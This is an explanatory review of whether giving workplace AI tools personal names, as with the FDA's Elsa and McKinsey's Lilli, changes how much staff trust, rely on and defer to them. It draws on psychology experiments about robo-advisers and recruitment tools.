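# Does giving workplace AI tools personal names change how much staff defer to them?

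## What are named workplace AI tools, and what counts as deferring to one?

Many large organisations give their staff an AI system for searching, summarising and drafting documents. Most of these tools run on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write and answer questions. Some organisations name the tool after what it does. Others give it a human first name, and some even list AI agents on the organisation chart. Choosing a name costs almost nothing, but it may affect how carefully people check the tool's work, how often they follow it when it is wrong, and whom they hold responsible for the mistakes.

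The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, launched one such tool, Elsa, in June 2025. It summarises reports of side effects, compares labels and writes code for databases, according to Food Processing's *FDA Names its Self-Developed AI Tool Elsa* (2025). Mendez reported in *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees* (2025) that, by the agency's own figures, more than 70% of its staff used Elsa by December 2025. Version 4.0 came out in May 2026 for everyone at the agency, "from scientific reviewers to investigators", and the FDA has begun to connect it to a platform that merges more than 40 separate data sources, so that staff don't have to upload each document by hand. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain.

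The consulting firm McKinsey has had an AI tool called Lilli since July 2023. When a consultant types in a question, Lilli searches the firm's archive, summarises five to seven relevant items with links, and lists colleagues who know the subject (McKinsey, *Meet Lilli, our generative AI tool*). It now drafts slides and proposals too. By the middle of 2025, more than 75% of employees used it every month, according to El Chmouri (2025) in *McKinsey leans on AI to make PowerPoints faster, draft proposals*. Entrepreneur's *McKinsey Consultants Are Letting New Technology Take Over an Essential Part* gives a later figure of over 500,000 prompts a month.

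Humphrey, a suite of AI programs that the UK government launched for officials in January 2025, has fared worse. It included Redbox for ministers' paperwork, Consult for public consultations and Parlex for predicting how members of Parliament might react to a new law, according to The Decoder's *UK government building AI suite nicknamed "Humphrey" to modernize public services*. The UK government's *Innovation and prototyping* records a later trial of Minute, a transcription program, with 400 users in 22 local authorities, and pilots of Parlex and similar tools in five government teams. The technology department has now closed Parlex and Redbox, along with a chatbot for Citizens Advice advisers and a support tool for pharmacists, according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul*. Humphrey is also an awkward example of a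 named tool, because the human name belonged to the suite, while the programs that officials opened had their own names, most of which describe the work.

BNY, the American bank, named its internal AI platform Eliza, and Epic, which makes medical-records software, calls its assistant for clinicians Art.

Many workplace AI tools don't have a first name. Modern Civil Service's *One Big Thing AI for All is live* (2025) describes Assist, a drafting tool that British government communicators built for themselves. McKinsey named its consultants' tool Lilli but called the one for its website visitors "Ask McKinsey". The FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), is piloting software that redacts private details from records before their release under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). In HHS's *SI FOIA Pilot Overview*, officials call it a "solution", a "system" or "the technology".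 Some names are harder to classify. Bain consultants use Sage, which can mean a wise person or a herb and is also a first name. Microsoft's Copilot is a brand name that also describes the tool's job.

Organisations say little about why they give AI tools human names, and their explanations vary. McKinsey named Lilli after Lillian Dombrowski, the first professional woman it hired, who joined in 1945 and became controller and corporate secretary. The firm said it chose the name because the platform is "as nimble, flexible, and thorough as she was", which praises the software as well as Dombrowski. Humphrey is named after the senior official in the BBC comedy *Yes, Minister*, who spends most of the series outmanoeuvring the minister he works for. The FDA gave no immediate explanation for Elsa. Witowski (2025), writing for the data company Definitive Healthcare, expands it as "Electronic Language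 System Assistant", which would make it an acronym, though staff would still see a woman's first name on the screen.

Matthew Kropp of the Boston Consulting Group described a more general motive in an interview for *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026). He said that managers who gave AI agents human traits or a place on the organization chart hoped staff would accept the technology more readily. Staff who do accept it may also check its work less closely.

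### Name, persona and role label

An AI tool with a personal name usually has a persona or a role label as well. Suppose a hospital buys a program that drafts discharge letters. The hospital could present it to doctors in three ways without changing the software or the letters. It could tell them that "Clara drafts the letters" and leave the screen as it was, in which case the tool has only a personal name. It could also give Clara a portrait, a warm voice and the pronoun "she", and have the tool write in the first person. That whole identity is a persona. Or it could announce that Clara has joined the discharge team as a "junior colleague", which is a role label, the organisation's term for the tool's place in the work.

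Each can vary without the others. McKinsey's Lilli, for example, has kept its name while descriptions of its role have changed. When it was new, an associate partner called it "a thought-sparring partner". By 2025 the firm's head of technology, Kate Smaje, regarded it as a member of each team of associates, El Chmouri reported. After a security researcher found a vulnerability in March 2026, McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) called it "our internal AI tool". These descriptions come from different people with different purposes, so the shift need not reflect any policy. The persona has stayed thin throughout, at least in what the firm publishes, where consultants who praise Lilli refer to it as "it".

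Separating the name from the job title matters because an experiment can easily change both at once. If researchers compare "Clara, your new colleague" with "the letter-drafting tool" and find that doctors miss more mistakes in Clara's letters, they cannot tell whether the name or the word "colleague" caused the difference. The result would not help a hospital decide whether to keep the name and drop the job title.

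### Trust, reliance and deference

Researchers also need to agree on whether they are measuring trust or reliance. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help its user reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is behaviour, meaning what a person does with the system's output.

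People's opinion of a tool can easily differ from how they use it. McKinsey's consultants are allowed to enter confidential client data into Lilli but not into ChatGPT, so a consultant with a low opinion of Lilli may still use it every day. Another person may rate a tool highly because it tends to agree with them, without ever testing it. So a first name that raises scores on a trust questionnaire may or may not lead people to let more errors through.

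Deference is narrower than reliance. It means accepting the tool's output in place of one's own checking or judgement. An FDA reviewer who checks Elsa's summary against the original reports, finds it sound and uses it has relied on Elsa without deferring to it, but one who pastes in the same summary unread has deferred. Because the finished file looks the same in both cases, telling them apart requires recording how the reviewers worked, or planting mistakes in the material (seeded errors) and seeing who catches them.

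Official rules requiring human review don't show whether staff defer to a tool. The FDA states that human experts verify what goes into Elsa, how it analyses it and how staff use the output. HHS states that analysts review and approve all of its redaction software's suggestions. In one test, that software made 148,813 redactions in about eight hours. At five seconds each, one analyst would need about 207 hours to approve them, and the rule gives a manager no way of knowing whether the analyst spent that long. The HHS software has no first name, so any temptation to approve its work without checking must have another cause.

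Elsa's answers need checking. Days after its launch, Al-Faruque (2025) spoke to employees for *FDA’s Elsa AI tool gets mixed response from some staff*. Some found the tool accurate, and others said it could give wrong answers. Later that month, agency officials told a conference that Elsa could not hallucinate (produce fluent falsehoods) if staff used it with document libraries, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. Such an assurance from management could well relax a reviewer more than any name would.

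One common route to deference is what psychologists call automation bias, which takes two forms. A person may follow automated output despite visible evidence against it, as when a reviewer copies a wrong dose from a summary while the correct one is open in the next window. Or a person may miss a problem because the software didn't flag it, as when a summary leaves out a death and nobody checks for one. Raees and Papangelis trace overreliance partly to a belief that the system is superior. They also describe the opposite failing, algorithm aversion, in which people discount advice because it came from a machine.

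Trust calibration is the degree to which a person's trust in a tool and reliance on it match the tool's actual reliability. Calibration is hard with current systems because they make mistakes where people don't expect them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described AI performance as "jagged", with leading systems excelling at some difficult tasks and failing at simpler ones. A reviewer who concentrates on the hard items may therefore miss errors in the easy ones.

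### Eighty right answers out of a hundred

How often staff agree with a tool is not enough to measure overreliance or underreliance. Suppose a tool answers 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a contract clause meets company policy, and gets 80 right. An employee accepts or reverses each answer. Overreliance is the number of wrong answers accepted, out of 20, and underreliance is the number of right answers reversed, out of 80. Because each question has only two possible answers, reversing an answer always corrects it if it was wrong and makes it wrong if it was right.

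| Reviewer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | Right answers reversed (underreliance) | Wrong answers reversed | Agreement with the tool | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a change of name | 60 | 8 | 20 | 12 | 68 | 72 |
| After: agreement rises on right answers | 70 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 78 | 82 |
| After: agreement rises on wrong answers | 60 | 18 | 20 | 2 | 78 | 62 |
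| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Accepts 80 answers at random | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 80 | 68 |

Suppose the organisation renames the tool and agreement rises from 68 to 78. If the ten extra answers the reviewer accepts are all right, the reviewer has become less needlessly suspicious, and the number of correct final answers rises from 72 to 82. If they are all wrong, that number falls to 62, and the reviewer catches only 2 of the 20 errors. A manager who tracked only agreement would see the same ten-point rise in both cases and might well report it as successful adoption.

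If 80 of a tool's 100 answers are correct, a reviewer who accepts 80 at random looks perfectly calibrated on average, because the acceptance rate equals the tool's accuracy. But that reviewer accepts about 16 of the 20 wrong answers. Raees and Papangelis therefore reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for people who can tell good advice from bad case by case and act on the difference.

Accepting everything yields 80 correct answers, compared with 72 for the cautious reviewer at the top. Complete deference to a fairly good tool can therefore produce more correct answers than clumsy checking. Whether it is the better policy depends on how serious the errors are. Overlooking a safety signal in a drug application is far worse than redoing a sound summary, and an organisation gains nothing from employing a reviewer to catch mistakes if that reviewer accepts everything.

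Agreement is also a weak measure because the reviewer might have given the same wrong answer unaided, which the table doesn't show. Many researchers deal with this by asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis examined, 20 split the decision into steps. But 20 of the 22 also used novices, so this literature is better evidence of how newcomers treat advice than of how an FDA reviewer with fifteen years' experience does.

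### The question in testable form

An experiment could keep the tool's output the same and test whether the name alone changes how many of the tool's errors staff accept.

To test whether a name changes deference, researchers would give two groups of staff the same 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, on the same screen and with the same role label. One group would see "Elsa" at the top and the other "Document Assistant". If people accept an average of 12 errors under "Elsa" and 8 under "Document Assistant", and the groups are large enough to rule out chance, the name has increased overreliance. If both groups accept 8 errors but the "Elsa" group reverses fewer right answers, the name has helped staff keep correct work. If the "Elsa" group reports more trust but neither count differs, the name has made staff like the tool more without changing how they treat its answers.

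Workplaces rarely allow such a clean comparison. Elsa launched under that name, so FDA staff never used the finished tool without it. The software later changed while the name stayed. Witowski described a tool that ran on Anthropic's Claude model in Amazon's government cloud in July 2025, and version 4.0 runs in Google's. The agency made something closer to a pure change of label on 16 November 2026, when it began to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence". The FDA (2026) explains that it did so under an executive order that defines the new term as covering the same technology as the old one. But the new wording applies across the whole agency, which leaves no group of staff on the old term for comparison, and it involves no first name.

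## Why might a name change how people treat a machine?

A first name gives staff no information about what a program can do. If FDA reviewers check Elsa's summaries less carefully than they would if the tool were called "Document Assistant", the difference must come from what the name leads them to assume or feel. Psychologists have proposed several ways a name could affect deference, some increasing it and others reducing it. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on something other than a first name.

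### Reasons to expect more deference

One explanation is habit. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, reviewed experiments in which people were polite to computers, returned their favours and applied gender stereotypes to them. They called this behaviour mindless because people who know that a computer has no feelings still follow the rules they learned for dealing with other people. They rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation.

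In the best-known of these experiments, from 1994, a computer taught Stanford students 20 facts about American culture, tested them and displayed praise for its own teaching. Students who then rated it on the same computer gave it 5.6 on average, while those who rated it on an identical computer in the next room gave it 4.5. Each group had only ten students. When Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 participants, both groups averaged 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new. Nass, Moon and Carney published a follow-up, *Are People Polite to Computers?*, in 1999, but Leichtmann and Nitsch tested the same idea with robots in 2020 and found no support for it.

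Desktop computers are a poor substitute for chatbots in this research, though. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still hold for large language models, which are newer and give richer social cues. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* suggests that frequent users may instead develop habits specific to machines and stop applying the ones they use with people. If so, politeness should fade fastest at a firm like McKinsey, where most employees use Lilli every month.

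Even if people are still polite to computers, this may not affect the work that matters. In the 1994 study, people stopped being polite when they moved to another computer. A reviewer who corrects Elsa's summary in a separate document is in a similar position, so politeness would mostly affect staff who challenge an answer inside the chat.

A second experiment from the same laboratory comes closer to measuring deference, because it tested whether people changed their answers. Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, asked 56 students to rank 12 items by their value for surviving in a desert, showed them a computer's ranking and let them revise their own. The researchers told some students that they were on the blue team with the "blue computer", and told others that they were working as individuals. The team label had no effect on anything the researchers measured. But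 students who expected the same evaluation as the computer moved their rankings significantly closer to the computer's.

The program built its ranking by shuffling each student's own, so the experiment shows how much students changed their rankings, not whether they were right to. The software could also do little more than display prepared text. Still, the result suggests that a manager who judges an analyst and an AI tool by one shared output target may encourage more deference than one who only calls the tool a teammate.

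A name might also change how people treat a machine by leading them to anthropomorphise it. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed that people attribute human characteristics to something more when knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to fit, when they want to understand and predict the thing's behaviour, and when they lack contact with other people. A first name acts on the first of these factors by bringing people to mind. The other two suggest who would be most susceptible, such as a new employee who works from home with a tool whose answers are hard to predict.

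Staff who treat a program as a person may overlook that it can do hard tasks well and still fail at easy ones, because people who can solve the hard problems in a field can usually solve the easy ones. A doctor who thinks of Clara, the letter-drafting program, as a clever junior colleague might check the diagnosis closely but not the patient's date of birth.

Some evidence suggests that familiarity with a technology weakens the effect. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), 122 students read about a chatbot called "Dr. A.I." that had given dangerous advice. Some read sentences that described the chatbot as acting, and others read sentences that described it as an instrument. The active wording led students with little AI experience to assign the chatbot more responsibility, but it did not have this effect on experienced students.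 The article also reports that Kopp and colleagues found in 2022 that factory workers saw a robot as more humanlike when the text described "Paul" waiting patiently than when it described "UR-5" in idle mode. A year later, they failed to repeat the result with technology students. In the Dr. A.I. study, students' scores on a questionnaire about their general tendency to anthropomorphize did not help predict how they judged the chatbot, which counts against the theory.

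The remaining argument for more deference is based on mind perception. A name suggests a person with a mind, and a mind that can plan and act seems competent enough to rely on. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* adds that users judge whether a program itself is trustworthy when it seems to have a lot of agency, but judge its designers when it seems to have little. Staff might therefore judge a tool called "Document Assistant" by the reputation of the department that built it, and one called "Elsa" by how the tool itself comes across.

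Some of the mental qualities people see in a machine are not reasons to take its advice. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) distinguish the belief that a model is intelligent from the belief that it is conscious or has emotions. According to *The Embodied Hijack*, they found that the mental states people attributed to a model predicted trust in its advice differently from judgments of its intelligence alone. A name that makes a program seem friendly or sensitive may not make it seem more competent.

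### Reasons to expect less deference

Many people believe that machines are accurate and free of bias, a belief that communication researchers call the machine heuristic. A human name could weaken this belief by suggesting that the program, like a person, sometimes performs badly. In Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?*, the psychologist Alexandra Harris-Watson explains that people generally prefer likeable colleagues to competent ones, but value competence more in AI. If a first name makes a program seem warmer and less precise, people may see in it less of the competence they value most.

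Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed members of the public a video of about five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In their second experiment, with 604 participants, the machine video made people less likely to rely on answers that were logically inconsistent. This is evidence against the idea that people simply trust a program more when they think of it as a machine. But the video also explained how the models produce text, and that explanation may have made viewers more careful than the word "machine" alone would have.

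A human name may also raise expectations that the tool then fails to meet. INSEAD Knowledge, which presents a theory and no new data, lists a name, gender and voice among the features that make a program seem to have agency. People dislike betrayal, and a failure feels more like betrayal when whoever failed seems to have had a choice. A wrong dose from Clara might therefore damage trust more than the same wrong dose from a letter-drafting tool. An error that nobody notices, such as an allergy Clara leaves out of a letter, would leave trust as high as before.

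Finally, things that seem almost human can make people uneasy, which roboticists call the uncanny valley. *What's in a Name?* (Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson, 2026) cites earlier work in which robots that seemed too capable of feeling unsettled people, and a study in which residents of a retirement home were more likely to use a robot if they saw less agency in it. This research mostly concerns robots with faces and bodies. A first name above a text box is a much weaker cue, so discomfort is the least convincing reason to expect staff to respond less favourably to a named office tool.

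The table sets out what each mechanism predicts if an organisation gives its tool a first name and changes nothing else.

| Mechanism | When the tool is right | When the tool is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | Staff reverse fewer answers in the chat | Staff challenge fewer errors in the chat |
| Expecting the tool to behave like a person | Staff spend less time checking easy items | Staff miss more errors in easy items |
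| Seeing a competent mind | Staff accept more answers | Staff accept more errors |
| Weaker belief in machine objectivity | Staff reverse more answers | Staff catch more errors |
| Disappointed expectations | Staff reverse more answers once they have noticed an error | Staff accept more errors at first, and fewer after noticing one |
| Discomfort | Staff ignore more good answers | Staff accept fewer errors, because they use the tool less |

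Most of these mechanisms would make staff more or less willing to accept the tool's answers, without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Whether that helps depends on the tool. The cautious reviewer in the earlier example accepted 60 of 80 right answers and 8 of 20 wrong ones, and finished with 72 correct. If giving the tool a first name halved the number of both right and wrong answers that the reviewer reversed, the final score would rise to 76, but 14 errors would get through instead of 8.

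If the tool gets only 40 answers right out of 100, the same reviewer would accept 30 of those and 24 of the 60 wrong ones and reverse the rest, for a final score of 66. Halving the reversals would cut the score to 53. Fewer reversals therefore slightly improve the results of a good tool but make those of a poor one much worse. The name stays on the screen even when an update makes the software worse.

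### When two effects cancel out

Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson tested part of this reasoning in a survey of employees and two experiments with undergraduates. They asked whether a label changes how much of a mind people see in an AI, and whether that changes how willing people are to work with it. They varied role labels and did not give the AI a first name.

The survey covered 751 people in the United States who used AI at work at least once a week. Each chose one AI they worked with and rated how much they saw it as a tool, a support and a teammate. Those who saw the AI more as a teammate tended to attribute more agency and experience to it than those who saw it more as a tool. Employees who perceived more agency also found the AI more useful and easier to use. The survey can't show what caused what. Someone might start to think of a program as a teammate because it has been useful for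 months.

In the first experiment, 485 students imagined a person or an AI joining their team as a "teammate" or as a "support". On a seven-point scale, they rated the AI's agency at 4.68 when it was a teammate and 4.35 when it was a support, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.062). The label did not significantly change how much experience they attributed to the AI. It also made no difference to how they saw a human newcomer, perhaps because people already assume that a human colleague has a mind.

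The second experiment had 505 students and used a sharper contrast, "teammate" against "tool". This time "teammate" raised both perceived agency and perceived experience. The researchers then split the label's effect on students' intention to interact with the AI into two parts:

total effect = indirect effect through perceived mind + direct effect

The word "teammate" had an indirect effect of +0.13 on students' intention to interact with the AI through perceived agency. This is how much the word raised perceived agency, multiplied by how much the intention to interact rose with each extra point of perceived agency. The direct effect, which is the difference between the labels when students see equal amounts of mind in the AI, was −0.35. So "teammate" made the AI seem more capable of planning and acting, which made students keener to work with it, but something else about the word put them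 off.

The two figures add up to −0.22, leaving aside any path through perceived experience. If the direct effect had been −0.13, the sum would have been zero. A researcher who compared only the two groups' average intentions would then have concluded that the label did nothing, when it had raised intentions through one path and lowered them through another. The researchers also measured how useful the AI seemed (+0.10 through agency, −0.27 directly) and how easy it seemed to interact with (+0.09 through agency, −0.42 directly). Something close to this cancellation happened for two of the three outcomes, where the label showed no significant correlation until the analysis took perceived mind into account.

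This kind of cancellation could also explain why studies of labels disagree. The positive path may be stronger among people who readily see minds in machines, and the negative path may be stronger among people who resent the label. An average across an organisation could hide both groups.

The researchers didn't measure what put students off, but they suggest that an AI "teammate" may make people feel threatened or worry about their jobs. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect support. In four experiments with 2,702 participants, describing an AI as autonomous raised perceived threat more than describing it as sentient did. If perceived autonomy is itself threatening, agency may both attract and repel people, and the division into a good path and a bad one is too simple.

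The statistical results also warrant caution because the researchers could randomly assign the labels but not perceived agency. Students who already liked AI may have both rated its agency higher and reported a stronger wish to use it. That would exaggerate the positive path and, because the two paths must add up to the total effect, make the direct effect look more negative than it was. Harris-Watson and colleagues report that the negative direct effect did not appear consistently across their studies.

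The analysis excluded nearly half of the students who began each experiment, mostly for failing questions that tested their attention or their understanding of the scenario. Staff who skim an announcement about a new AI teammate may be more like the excluded students than the careful readers who remained. The students also only said what they would do and never used an AI, so the results don't show whether they would have let a mistake through.

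### Presenting a role and perceiving one

An organisation can choose what to call its AI tool without controlling what staff think the tool is. Harris-Watson and colleagues distinguish the role an organisation presents from the role a person perceives. In their survey, employees who perceived their AI as a teammate were consistently more favourable to it, but presenting an AI to students as a teammate had mixed results. Renaming the software therefore may not produce the goodwill found in the survey.

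Hoffmann, Wollstein and colleagues (2026), in *Working With AI*, found that people may not notice the role an AI is presented as having. In the spring of 2024, they asked volunteers in Germany to imagine a working day in recruitment or research, supported by an AI described as either a tool or a teammate. Of the 217 people in the final sample, about 150 read about an AI and the rest read about a human assistant. The researchers then asked what role the AI seemed to play.

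The two groups gave almost the same answers. On a five-point scale, people whose text called the AI a teammate rated it 2.68 as a teammate, and those whose text called it a tool rated it 2.56. On a scale from 1 (tool) to 100 (teammate), the averages were 31 and 28, so both groups saw the AI as closer to a tool. None of the differences was statistically significant.

People who saw the AI as more of a teammate also reported a stronger sense of team cohesion. The correlation was high (0.80), but the researchers acknowledge that the two questionnaires may measure nearly the same thing. One is about whether the AI and the person form a social unit, and the other is about whether they have a good relationship.

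Hoffmann and colleagues suggest several reasons why the label had little effect. Their teammate scenario described communication and shared work but no emotion, so the contrast may have been too weak. Reading about a working day is also different from living through one. People may already have firm views about what AI is, which a page of text won't change. The study began in a student seminar, and the researchers settled on the published hypotheses after they had seen this result.

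The experiment was also small, with 81 people in the tool group and 65 in the teammate group, so it could reliably detect only differences of almost half a standard deviation or more. The difference on the teammate scale was about 0.15. The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect that one with 505 students can detect. The result is therefore compatible with *What's in a Name?*, and it makes a large effect of role labels unlikely, at least for people who only read about the AI.

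A larger study, *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025), gave 529 people news stories that described language models in either human or computational terms. The wording also did not change the mental capacities people attributed to the models. Chen and colleagues did change people's beliefs, but with a narrated video that argued for several minutes that language models could be companions. Their videos about machines and tools did not change beliefs about the models' mental capacities.

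A first name is a much smaller cue than a video, and probably a smaller one than the word "teammate", which describes the tool's role in the work. But staff see a name every time they open the program, while participants in these experiments saw the label once. Repetition might strengthen the association with a person, or it might turn "Elsa" into another word for the software. To find out which, researchers would have to ask staff what they think the tool is, as well as count the errors they accept. If they only counted errors and the name made no difference, they couldn't tell whether staff had ignored it or had come to see the tool differently but still checked its work the same way.

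## What happens when only the name is changed?

Very few researchers have given a machine a first name and left everything else the same. Three studies come close, all of them about robo-advisers, which are programs that recommend or manage investments. A fourth gave a recruitment tool a name along with a photograph and a pronoun. People followed the named machine more in one study and less in another, and in the other two the difference could have been due to chance. The studies measured agreement, stated intentions or willingness to hold an investment, but not how many wrong answers people accepted.

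### Charles, the robo-adviser

Hodge, Mendoza and Sinha (2021), in *The Effect of Humanizing Robo-Advisors on Investor Judgments*, compared named and unnamed advisers, both human and automated. In their first experiment, 108 MBA students each received an investment recommendation from one of these advisers. The named robo-adviser was called Charles, according to *Don’t name your robo-adviser*. Students relied more on the robo-adviser when it had no name, but the effect was reversed for the human adviser.

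Szeli (2020), in *UX in AI*, quotes the figures from a 2018 draft of the study. Szeli describes the measure as the students' likelihood of following the advice, so the figures are probably average ratings rather than the share of students who followed it.

| Adviser | With a name | Without a name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 73.6% | 54.7% | +18.9 points |
| Robo-adviser | 59.2% | 69.7% | −10.5 points |

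Adding a name lowered the robo-adviser's rating by about ten points and raised the human adviser's by nearly nineteen. If the groups were the same size, each had only 27 students, so the ten-point drop could easily be much smaller or larger in another sample.

A working-paper version of the study, *The Effect of Humanizing Robo-Advisors on Investor Judgments* (2018), also tested how participants' reliance changed after they learned that the recommendation had done worse than other investments. Their reliance fell more for the less human-like of the two robo-advisers. The theory of disappointed expectations predicts the opposite, that a failure will reduce reliance more when the machine is human-like. But participants had relied more on the less human-like robo-adviser to begin with, so they had more reliance to lose. If the pattern held at work, a mistake might reduce staff's reliance on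 "Document Assistant" more than their reliance on Elsa.

Hodge and colleagues ran a second experiment to explain the first result. People relied less on a named robo-adviser than on an unnamed one when they thought its task was relatively complex, but more when they thought the task was relatively simple. The simple task was rebalancing, or buying and selling to bring a portfolio back to its planned mix.

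Szeli draws one possible explanation from older research, in which a name made a technology seem simple and so unsuited to difficult work. *Don't name your robo-adviser* offers another, based on people's belief that machines are objective. A machine called Charles is neither someone they know nor an impersonal machine, and people may want one or the other for a hard task.

### A portfolio that keeps falling

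Szeli tested the name Charles with a more varied group. In December 2019, 258 people in Germany started an online survey, about half of them customers of a robo-adviser called Ginmon. Each person watched an imaginary €10,000 portfolio lose value over several months and chose at five points whether to hold or sell it. The screen called the manager "Anlageberater Charles" (investment adviser Charles), "Anlageberater", "Algorithmus Charles" or "Algorithmus", so the two algorithm groups differed only in the name.

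Most people, 62%, never sold. Szeli used a method that compares how quickly people in each group sold and also takes account of those who never did, with the named human adviser as the baseline. People sold at 2.09 times the baseline rate when the manager was "Algorithmus" and at 2.93 times when it was "Algorithmus Charles". Dividing the second figure by the first gives the effect of the name on the algorithm:

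2.93 ÷ 2.09 ≈ 1.4

People sold about 1.4 times as fast when the algorithm had a name. Szeli didn't test this comparison directly, but the margins of error in the published results imply a 95% range of roughly 0.8 to 2.3. The data are therefore compatible with the name making no difference, and also with it doubling the rate of selling.

Szeli tested whether a name affects human and automated managers differently. The evidence for a difference was weak in the whole sample (p ≈ 0.14) but stronger among the 110 people who had never used Ginmon (p = 0.015), who sold about twice as fast under "Algorithmus Charles" as under "Algorithmus". Among the 113 customers, the ratio was only about 1.1. This agrees with the evidence that experience with a technology weakens the effect of human-like wording. But the customers were also 18 years older on average, and 93% of them were men, compared with 70%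 of the others, so something other than experience may explain the gap. They also already had a named algorithm managing their money, since Ginmon calls its own Apeiron.

Szeli then copied the whole dataset to explore what a larger sample might show, and the p-value for the whole group fell to 0.036. This isn't evidence of a real difference, because copying the answers makes any difference look more certain, including one that arose by chance.

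The experiment is unusual because the machine was doing badly. The portfolio never recovered, so people who sold sooner lost less money. If the name did make them sell faster, it made them less tolerant of poor performance, which in an office would mean less overreliance. The comparison with office work is loose, though, because participants had handed over control and could only stay or leave, whereas someone reviewing an AI summary can correct one line and keep the rest. A few bad months also don't prove that a fund manager has made a mistake.

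Afterwards, Szeli asked the participants to divide €10,000 between an algorithm and a human adviser. They gave 70% to the algorithm, although people had sold the algorithm's portfolio sooner than the human's. The allocation task alone would have suggested a strong preference for algorithms.

### Alex and the romantic partner

The result most favourable to using a name comes from Erik Hermann and Max Alberhasky's article *The Trusted Partner for financial decision making*. They ran four experiments on people in relationships, according to Dolan's (2026) *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted as a romantic partner*. Participants imagined inheriting $10,000, chose between a riskier fund and a safer one, and then rated how likely they were to follow advice to switch to the other.

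In the second experiment, 298 people received advice from their partner, an unnamed robo-adviser or a robo-adviser given the gender-neutral name Alex. People were about as likely to accept advice from Alex as from their partner, and they trusted both significantly more than the unnamed robo-adviser. The researchers attribute this mainly to affective trust, the feeling that an adviser cares about you, and less to belief in the adviser's competence.

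The "as likely as a partner" comparison is less precise than it sounds, so the effect may be smaller than the phrase suggests. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of up to 0.4 standard deviations between Alex and the partner. The evidence that Alex did better than the unnamed robo-adviser is stronger, but only one of the four experiments tested a name, while all four found a preference for a partner over an unnamed AI.

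The design also makes it impossible to say whether the extra trust was a good thing, because the adviser always recommended whichever fund the participant hadn't picked. That advice was neither right nor wrong, so accepting it showed neither good judgement nor overreliance. Participants did say they would give up their own choice more readily for Alex, which is close to deference. Hermann told Dolan that designers should aim for calibrated trust instead of as much trust as possible.

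### Maya, ZAX-D2 and "AI"

Sánchez Olszewski (2024), in *Designing Human-AI Systems*, studied recruitment rather than investment and recorded decisions about individual cases. In the study, 750 online participants from the United States and the United Kingdom acted as recruiters. They read the grades, work experience and test scores of 15 business-school graduates, five of them for practice, and decided whom to interview. For each candidate, they also saw a probability of success from a simple statistical model that was right 83% of the time.

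One group received a "Maya recommendation" with a photograph of a real woman, and Maya was introduced as "she". Another saw "ZAX-D2", with a picture of a humanoid robot and the pronoun "it". The third saw only "AI" and no picture. The experiment also varied whether the tool gave the chance of success, the chance of failure or both. Sánchez Olszewski expected people to follow Maya more, and measured how often their decisions matched the tool's recommendation.

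The tool's identity had no detectable effect on agreement across all participants (p = 0.23) or among those who passed at least one of two attention checks (p = 0.24). The p-value fell below 0.10 only among the 360 people who passed both checks (p = 0.079). In that group, people agreed with Maya 3.99 percentage points less often than with "AI" (p = 0.0987), a difference of about one candidate in 25.

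In the abstract, Sánchez Olszewski says that anthropomorphism "significantly affected" agreement. The result only just passes a significance threshold of 0.10, and most psychologists use a stricter threshold of 0.05.

It was also one of nine tests, which covered three possible effects in each of three versions of the sample. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.10 would be 1 − 0.9⁹, or about 61%. The samples overlap, so the true chance is lower, but even three independent tests would give 27%. A single result like this one is therefore unsurprising even if Maya made no difference.

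Participants took the attention checks after meeting Maya, ZAX-D2 or "AI", so the tool's identity could have influenced who passed. In the Maya group 51% passed both checks, compared with 45% in the "AI" group. That gap may well be chance, but excluding people who fail can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. Sánchez Olszewski acknowledges this risk of bias and so also reports results for all participants. Those results are the better guide, and they show no effect.

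Even a firm result would be weak evidence about the name's effect, because Maya also had a face and a gender. Participants may have disliked the photograph. Sánchez Olszewski didn't ask whether they saw Maya as more human than "AI", so the experiment can't show that they noticed a human identity.

It is also unclear whether agreeing less would have been a mistake, because the model was wrong about roughly one candidate in six. The dataset records which candidates had found a job, so the study could have reported how many of the model's errors each group accepted, but it reports only overall agreement.

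### Language models and people at work

Participants in these studies dealt with an imaginary adviser or a simple statistical model. No published experiment seems to have changed only the first name of a tool built on a large language model and then measured what people do with its answers.

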